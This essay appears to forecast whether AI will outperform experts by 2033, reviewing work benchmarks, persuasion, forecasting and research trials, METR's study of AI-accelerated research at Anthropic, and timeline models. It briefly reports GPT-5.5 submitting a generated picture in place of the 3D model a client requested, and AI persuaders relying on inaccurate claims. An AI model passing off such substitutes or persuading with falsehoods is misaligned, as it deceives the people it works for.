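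Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by 10 November, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, scored 20.8%. The test's leaderboard, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no confidence intervals. Treating the 240 projects as a random sample gives a range of about 35% to 47% for Fable 5.2, so its lead over the others is too large to attribute to chance.

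Some of the rise comes from better working conditions. In the first round, agents had one hour and little relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a larger budget and a second agent that criticized each draft as a demanding client would. The models themselves therefore improved less than the scores did, though the later scores are no less valid, since a real user could set up AI in the same way.

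The Center for AI Safety says the score doubles every three months, which can't continue for long because the share of projects passed can't exceed 100%. Extrapolating the odds, the ratio of passes to failures, makes more sense. If the odds keep growing at their average rate since October 2025, the best system will pass 90% of the projects in about August 2027. The latest jump comes from a single model, and starting from the second-best score instead gives mid-2028. Both dates are years before May 2033, though the last few projects may be much harder than the rest.

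It is unclear how reliable the judging will be at these higher scores. In the original study, evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each failed 97% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

AI judges would be cheaper than human ones but are not yet accurate enough. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models' work. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator rather than from the 3D model the client wanted. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D model to catch this, and using professional software is one of the things AI is worst at.

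### Why the two tests disagree

One model, GPT-5.2, was tested on both at about the same time. It won or tied 71% of comparisons on GDPval and passed 2.5% of the freelance projects. It had a higher reasoning setting on GDPval, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

Stronger human competitors can't explain it either. GDPval's professionals had worked for employers such as Goldman Sachs and Boeing. The freelancers had worked an average of about 2,300 hours on Upwork, a little over one full-time year, though many presumably had other experience.

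Length does not seem to explain the difference, even though the freelance projects took people four times as long on average. The Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate on them did not fall as the human working time rose, and if anything rose slightly. AI can produce digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet it fails at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music. This is also a reason to be cautious about extrapolating METR's time horizons from software to other work, because the method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI.

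The type of work matters more. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, and they usually produce documents, spreadsheets or slides. The freelance projects include architecture, animation, product design and music, where an agent has to use unfamiliar software and then look at or listen to the result. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop did not run on the agents' computers, so the agents had to use weaker substitutes. But even with more software and much more time than the first agents, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, scored only about 4%.

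The trials also use different standards for success. A grader comparing two insurance reports may prefer the AI's despite a clumsy table, because the human's report has faults too. But a client who ordered a floor plan and matching pictures of a house can't use them if the windows are in different places from one picture to the next.

This standard can be severe. Suppose a project has ten parts, all of which must be right, and the AI has the same independent chance of getting each one right. At 69% per part, it would complete about 2% of projects, and at 92% it would complete about 43%. Real projects are less tidy, but the example shows how moderate improvements in the parts can produce a sharp rise in finished projects.

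Both tests give the AI all the information it needs and nothing else, which makes them easier than an ordinary office job. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from GDPval tasks, the AI did worse.

A third test, APEX-Agents, hides the useful documents among irrelevant ones. Its tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and take an expert about two hours. According to Brand and Burnham, the best score in February 2026 was 30%. That low score fits the idea that messy surroundings make work harder for AI, but the test's makers revised the tasks to make them difficult for models. Also, an AI marked the answers against a checklist.

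Epoch AI has tried AI on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where the model has to gather the context itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the scoring criteria on average. In an earlier, smaller attempt by an Epoch AI researcher, AI failed every task. An employer might reject work that meets most of the criteria, so the 65% score doesn't mean that the models finished 65% of the tasks.

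### Persuasion

AI has most clearly outperformed experts at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems or people tried to persuade 6,923 participants in written chats. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

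| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The debaters were well placed to win. Four were world champions, and the group chose the proposals. They were paid to research them and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier chats. Their results improved by only one point, which could easily have been chance.

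In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with a chat about something else, and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1.

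AI seems to win mainly by writing faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI also stated fewer checkable facts per chat, about 12 instead of 37. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

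The result is still evidence for the 2023 claim, because speed is part of skill in many jobs and an employer who wanted a persuader would have no reason to slow the AI down. But the tie suggests that AI is no better than a good debater at choosing what to say in 50 words.

Most of the effect had also faded five to ten months later. AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. In Study 4, participants made a new decision about donating after four and a half months, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it.

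The trial tested only written chats between strangers. Some of a canvasser's skill may lie in tone of voice and presence, which typed messages can't convey. Hackenburg and colleagues add that experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better than the people they tested.

### Forecasting

ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems against superforecasters. The superforecasters still led in early 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. On questions taken from prediction markets, their error score was 0.40, compared with 0.59 for the best AI.

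The usual measure of error is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so Good Judgment's figures are probably on a different scale, or have a misplaced decimal point. Only the ratio between them is informative, and by that measure the AI's error was almost 50% higher than the superforecasters'.

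Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in their staying ahead, but its objections to the test are reasonable. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to data matters more than judgement. With new AI systems entering every two weeks, one might also beat the human score by luck.

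These objections mean that a future AI win on ForecastBench would be weaker evidence than it appears. They don't explain the superforecasters' lead, because most of them describe advantages for AI. Developers have released several generations of models since that lead was measured, so it may be out of date.

### Open-ended research

The METR tasks on which AI did worst required judgement about research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a larger scale. It used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet published. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data.

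Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and more money for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, one AI paper scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections. One reviewer called the choice of methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the projects with similar results.

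The agents did all the engineering without help. They rented and repaired computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents failed at deciding what the evidence showed and what to do next. They began with ideas much like the original authors' but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

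Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems but argue that the papers were plainly poor.

But no human researcher attempted the questions under the same conditions. The original authors had worked on them for months, and a good researcher with six days might also have produced a paper that NeurIPS would reject. The trial shows that AI fell short of published experts' finished work, but not how much better an expert would have done in the same time. The agents left money unspent and reached their conclusions early, which suggests that more time alone would not have been enough.

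Other AI systems have had papers accepted after blind review, including one at the main conference of a language-research society in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues give these acceptances little weight because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

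### Novices in a laboratory

Laboratory biology is the only kind of physical work with a large trial, but that trial tested people with AI assistance, not AI alone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the web alone or the web and the leading language models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, both groups tried to learn techniques that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

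Only four of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of 76 without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the difference was not significant. But so few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters. The group with AI did get further through most of the individual steps. At growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of significance.

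AI seems to help much more when the whole task is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and on several tests the assisted novices came close to or surpassed human experts. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of hands-on work. But both groups in the laboratory study named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a movement is easier to copy from a video than from a written description.

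The result is only indirect evidence about the models' skill, because a system might know as much as an expert biologist and still be unable to turn a beginner into one in eight weeks. The models also often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, so their knowledge fell short of expert level. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

### How many fields the trials cover

The table lists who came out ahead in each field and the newest AI that took part.

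| Field | What people compared | Result | Newest AI tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office documents in 44 occupations | AI's work and a professional's (Patwardhan and colleagues; Brand and Burnham) | AI ahead: 60% wins, 14% ties | GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026 |
| Freelance design, video, audio and data projects | AI's work and a freelancer's (Mazeika and colleagues; Welingelichte Kringen) | Freelancers ahead: AI matched them on 41% | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
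| Banking, consulting and corporate law | AI's answers and a checklist (Brand and Burnham) | No human opponent: AI scored 30% | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| Work at a research organisation | AI's work and the standard for staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye) | AI met 65% of the criteria | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 |
| Written persuasion | Changes in opinions and donations (Hackenburg and colleagues) | AI ahead | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 |
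| Forecasting | Accuracy against superforecasters (Good Judgment) | Superforecasters ahead | Models of early 2026 |
| AI research | AI's papers and the conference standard (Kirgis and colleagues) | Reviewers rejected both main papers | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Laboratory biology | Novices with and without AI (Hong and colleagues) | No significant difference; not a test of AI alone | Models of mid-2025 |
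| Medicine | Only the digital tasks of health-care occupations in GDPval | No separate result | GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026 |
| Teaching, negotiation and managing people | Almost nothing in these trials | None | None |
| Skilled trades, surgery and other physical work | Nothing in these trials | None | None |

Medicine is important to the claim, but GDPval is a poor guide to how well AI can do a doctor's work. The test leaves out physical tasks, conversations and anything that requires access to personal information, which excludes most of a doctor's contact with patients. A high score would show that AI can write a good clinical document from a complete set of facts, but not that it can get those facts from a frightened patient who leaves many of them out.

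Trials outside medicine have the same exclusions. The freelance projects leave out tutoring, project management and any other work that requires talking to the client or working in a team. They cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, so even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could do all remote work. GDPval's 44 occupations are about 5% of the 831 in the American wage data that OpenAI used, although the people in them together earn $3 trillion a year.

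Some evidence suggests that the results for written work apply beyond the occupations tested. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues asked experienced workers to assess AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and collected over 60,000 assessments. They found that AI tends to improve gradually across many tasks at once, rather than in sudden jumps on a few. But they chose tasks that a language model could attempt, so their finding doesn't extend to work such as plumbing or calming an angry customer in a shop.

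If a "domain" in the 2023 claim means the self-contained written tasks of an office occupation, AI had probably passed the typical professional in most of the domains tested by early 2026. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel uses a higher standard, the 90th percentile, at which a system should do at least as well as about nine in ten professionals. GPT-5.2 Pro's figure was 74%, though OpenAI had selected the professionals in the comparison for their strong records.

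None of these trials tested a whole job, so if a domain means a whole occupation, they don't yet show AI ahead of experts in any domain. They left out work such as dealing with clients and colleagues and deciding what needs doing, which is also the hardest to test in a trial. AI might therefore exceed experts at some whole jobs before anyone has measured it. If physical occupations count, the trials also provide almost no evidence about a large share of the domains in the claim.

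## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI research matters more to a forecast for 2033 than any other field in these trials, because an AI that is good at it could help build better AI for all the others. Each new model might then speed up work on the next, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. If that has begun, past trends understate how far AI will progress by 2033.

Faster research could also make up for slower growth in computing power. By the figures given earlier, compute and better algorithms together add 1.18 factors of ten a year. That would fall to 0.65 if developers stopped increasing their spending on each training run. If AI made algorithms improve twice as fast, the total would be 1.13 even after that slowdown, almost as much as before.

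### A model of the feedback

Let A be the quality of AI algorithms, so that A doubles when developers need half as much compute for the same ability. In a simple model from the economics of research, the growth rate of A is

g = c × R<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

where R is research effort and c is a constant. λ determines how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is probably below 1, because people who work on the same problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β determines how quickly improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

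Without help from AI, R grows only when companies hire more people or buy more computers for experiments. If AI does the research, R can grow in proportion to A. Substituting R = kA, where k is a constant, gives

g = c × k<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>λ−β</sup>

so growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller.

Suppose λ is 0.8 and the first doubling of A takes eight months, as Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models suggests. If β is 0.4, each doubling takes 24% less time than the one before, so the second takes six months and the fifth less than three. The first ten take 31 months, compared with 80 if every doubling took eight months. If β is 1.2, each doubling takes 32% longer than the one before, and the first ten take 31 years.

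But the second case leaves out hiring and new chips. If companies also expand those inputs at a steady rate h, growth settles at λh / (β − λ), compared with λh / β if AI doesn't help. With λ at 0.8 and β at 1.2, AI makes progress three times as fast, but progress doesn't keep accelerating, so a large speed-up doesn't prove that a runaway process has started.

λ and β are hard to measure, partly because companies don't publish their research effort and partly because estimates of algorithmic progress vary so much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 METR research note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discusses a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

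The main objection to the accelerating case is that research also needs compute. Suppose R = L<sup>0.4</sup> × K<sup>0.6</sup>, where L is researchers' labour and K is the compute for experiments. If AI multiplies only the labour, doubling A raises R by 32%. The effective value of λ is then 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which is less than a β of 0.4, so growth slows. Better algorithms would partly ease the shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs, and developers are still buying chips. But a million AI researchers might still achieve much less than we would expect from their number if they all had to wait for the same computers.

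### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most direct evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, which let outside researchers examine its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November after eleven weeks of work at the company. The METR team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff and held around 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team also saw data on training compute, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

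METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR also thinks progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

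METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which makes the result more remarkable. By the earlier industry figures, compute contributes 0.70 of the 1.18 factors of ten a year. For the total to grow 1.9 times as fast while compute kept growing at that rate, algorithms would have to improve about three times as fast. METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely for much the same reason, since it would take a remarkable increase in inputs other than compute.

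METR estimates that AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. If so, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR calls the 80% figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and does not yet make major contributions on its own, though METR saw signs that this could change soon.

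Anthropic's own recent estimates were lower. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document published with that model in September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. It did not claim that progress had doubled in speed. In a later card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, it put the speed-up at 1.7x. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

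These unreleased models are useful evidence, but they could exaggerate the acceleration. Models finish training some time before their public release, so if METR dated older models by release and newer ones by the end of training, the recent trend would look too steep. The Indian Express reports that three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026, and the only older one it mentions dates from 2022.

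The result also depends on how METR analyses the scores. Reasonable choices give figures from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including models from all developers gives 1.4x. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic trains its models less for benchmarks than its rivals do. If the first explanation is right, the speed-up is smaller than 1.9x.

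METR adds that AECI mainly measures tasks with checkable answers, so AI research may not have sped up as much for less clearly defined work. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025. But METR could be underestimating the speed-up, because some growth rates had recently increased again and AECI has sometimes understated gains in real-world use. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data.

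Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the report, which runs to about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. His reason is plausible, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement.

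METR has a record of disagreeing with Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought that Anthropic's public report in August understated the acceleration.

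### Whether AI is the cause

According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's speed-up, though their analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Some of the spending also pays for the computers that run AI agents, so some of the progress could be attributed to either AI or spending.

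Anthropic was also catching up with its rivals for part of the period, and reproducing known advances is easier than making new ones. OpenAI's results show a much smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, a Russian report on the company's November figures, gives growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the ECI, compared with 14 on Epoch AI's. The two versions aren't fully comparable, since OpenAI's models score higher on its own. Even so, if AI had doubled the pace of progress at every leading company, a clearer change should have appeared by now.

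Employees report much larger gains than the benchmarks show. In informal polls at Anthropic, people who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because respondents gave them little thought and because speeding up individuals speeds up the whole company by less. In a separate survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI made their work 2 times as valuable, up from 1.3 times a year before. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

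The amount of code Anthropic produces may be a better measure. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) argues that this implies coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

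A comment on Kwa's argument shows why an eightfold increase is surprising. Suppose coding takes half a researcher's time and every piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work. Then even instant coding could only double the amount of useful code. So either agents can replace some of that other work, for example by trying many versions instead of planning one carefully, or much of the extra code contributes little.

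*My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment from early 2026, estimated that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Engineering is only part of research, so overall progress would have sped up by less. Based on all the evidence, AI is probably speeding up AI research, but it is much less certain that the pace has doubled across the industry.

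### What OpenAI's agents can and can't do

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, shows how often agents finish such tasks without anyone stepping in.

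| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

"Intern" is a rather generous word for an agent that fails at most tasks that take a person a day. The figures also cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may reflect changes in what they delegate. The success rate would rise even if the agents were no better if researchers learned to avoid hopeless tasks, but it would understate the improvement if they gave better agents harder work.

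Success varies greatly with the type of work:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks. It adds that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

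Researchers use the agents heavily despite these failures. In October, the average researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with both a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

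OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its compute. By these answers, agents would make a team about 1.7 times as productive (1 / 0.6) if output were proportional to headcount, or 1.4 times (1 / 0.7) if it were proportional to compute. People might answer differently if they had to make the trade, but they seem to find compute harder to give up than colleagues. This supports the objection that compute could limit a feedback loop.

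People still supply most of the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named and said AI helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea.

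Researchers also said that agents lack "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. The agents in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues had the same weakness. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. The change between two models released about two and a half months apart gives some reason for that doubt, though a few interviews can't establish a trend.

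By Anthropic's measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. In one example, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to put the repair into use. The measure weights tasks by how long they would take a person and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

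According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated these figures and found that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year. The data support the first date better than the second. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran without supervision, so even a share of 100% would not mean that Claude could do the research alone.

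### The gap between benchmarks and real work

The technology writer Ramez Naam claims that METR's chart overstates what AI does in practice. To support this, he compares 80% horizons on METR's scale with those in company records. He estimates the newest models' horizons on METR's scale from their ECI scores, using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points.

Agents inside Google reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes, according to data Google published with Gemini 4 Argon. Naam puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, after raising the company's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools. The horizons he estimated from ECI scores were 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

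Part of this gap was already known, because METR times people who are new to a project, while company records are more likely to use the time of an expert who knows the field. Naam notes that such an expert might finish up to ten times as fast. If the difference is tenfold, a gap of about three to four times remains, which messy instructions and stricter standards could plausibly explain. This reply supports METR's measurements of its own tasks, but also Naam's conclusion that people shouldn't read them as the length of an expert's work that AI can do.

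The gap also depends on the success rate. Fitting METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two success rates for October, using the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. METR's November figure for GPT-6 Astra was roughly 40 hours, 18 times as long. The same calculation with OpenAI's March rates gives about 50 minutes, so OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled roughly every five months, while its 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% estimates are especially uncertain because 80% lies well outside the measured range, but the results suggest that both sides can find support in the same data.

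One possible reason the 80% horizon barely moved is that some delegated tasks fail regardless of their length. If a fifth of requests were too vague to carry out or depended on broken tools, even a perfect agent would succeed at most 80% of the time. Naam tries to correct for this, but he has to guess how common such tasks are. It is also fair to count some of these failures against AI, because a human colleague would ask what a vague request meant.

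For a forecast to 2033, the growth rate matters more than the size of the gap. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at four months each. If OpenAI's 50% horizon on real research tasks starts at 2.2 hours in October 2026 and doubles every five months, it would reach a work-year in late 2030. If it doubles every seven months, it would reach a work-year in mid-2032. If the 80% horizon, which is growing much more slowly, is a better guide to dependable work, AI would not reach a work-year by the 2033 deadline.

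### The AI Futures Project's forecast

A forecasting model from the AI Futures Project combines METR's time horizons with the feedback effect of AI on AI research. It first estimates how long a task AI must be able to complete to automate software engineering. It then projects when the time horizon will reach that length, accounting for any speedup AI brings to the research that lengthens the horizon. Users can adjust the assumptions and see how the forecast dates change.

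The model's first major milestone is an "automated coder". *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI", is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If physical work doesn't count, this is a higher bar than the skill part of the 2023 claim.

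The project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI automating coding in 2027, but by January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. An important reason for the later dates was that, in their new model, AI gave less help before it could fully automate coding. In April 2026 they moved these medians earlier, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

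METR's new task collection and the results of newer models led both forecasters to expect faster growth. They had assumed that the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now assumed 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

If Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a fifth of its 12-hour 50% horizon, that 80% horizon would have to double 9.7 times to reach one year of work. Starting in February 2026, this would take until mid-2030 at 5.5 months per doubling, or until spring 2029 at 4 months. Requiring three years of work instead of one would add 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster pace. Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date is earlier still, presumably because each doubling takes less time than the last in his version of the model, as AI speeds up research.

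Naam's criticism weakens this model less than it seems to, because the model requires a horizon long enough to allow for a gap between tests and real work. Dividing one year on METR's scale by 33 gives about 60 hours of real work, or a week and a half. An agent that reliably completed assignments of that length might well be more valuable to an AI company than its human engineers. The slow growth Naam finds at 80% is a bigger problem, since the dates depend on the horizon continuing to double quickly.

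Kokotajlo and colleagues also note that some researchers inside AI companies expect automated research even sooner, though they give these claims little weight. METR's November estimate that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months fits Kokotajlo's assumption, but OpenAI's records suggest slower growth on real tasks. Even if Lifland's mid-2030 date is right, automated coders would have almost three years before May 2033 to help produce AI that outperforms experts in other fields. Whether that would be enough time depends on how much the speedup in AI research improves AI at work whose results are hard to check.

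## How AI's output compares with a large corporation's

Faster research should lead to more capable AI, but the output part of the 2023 claim depends on how much work people get AI to do. One can measure that work by revenue, by value added (revenue minus bought inputs) or by the hours people would have needed to do it themselves. AI in late 2026 is still well below a large corporation in revenue and value added. It may already match one in hours, depending on how much of the work that people and AI do together is credited to AI.

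### Revenue

Walmart, the largest company by revenue when OpenAI's executives wrote their post, took in $611 billion in the year to January 2023. Amazon took in $514 billion in 2022. Both have since passed $700 billion a year, but the claim is about corporations as they were in 2023.

Outsiders knew AI companies' revenue only from press reports and the companies' own announcements until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, appeared. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives Anthropic's revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Adding the last quarter of 2025 gives about $35 billion for the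 year to September 2026.

The companies prefer to announce a run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year. The usual method is to multiply the latest month's revenue by 12 (Willison, 2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* puts Anthropic's run rate at $71 billion on 30 September, twice the company's revenue over the previous year, and at $81 billion a month later.

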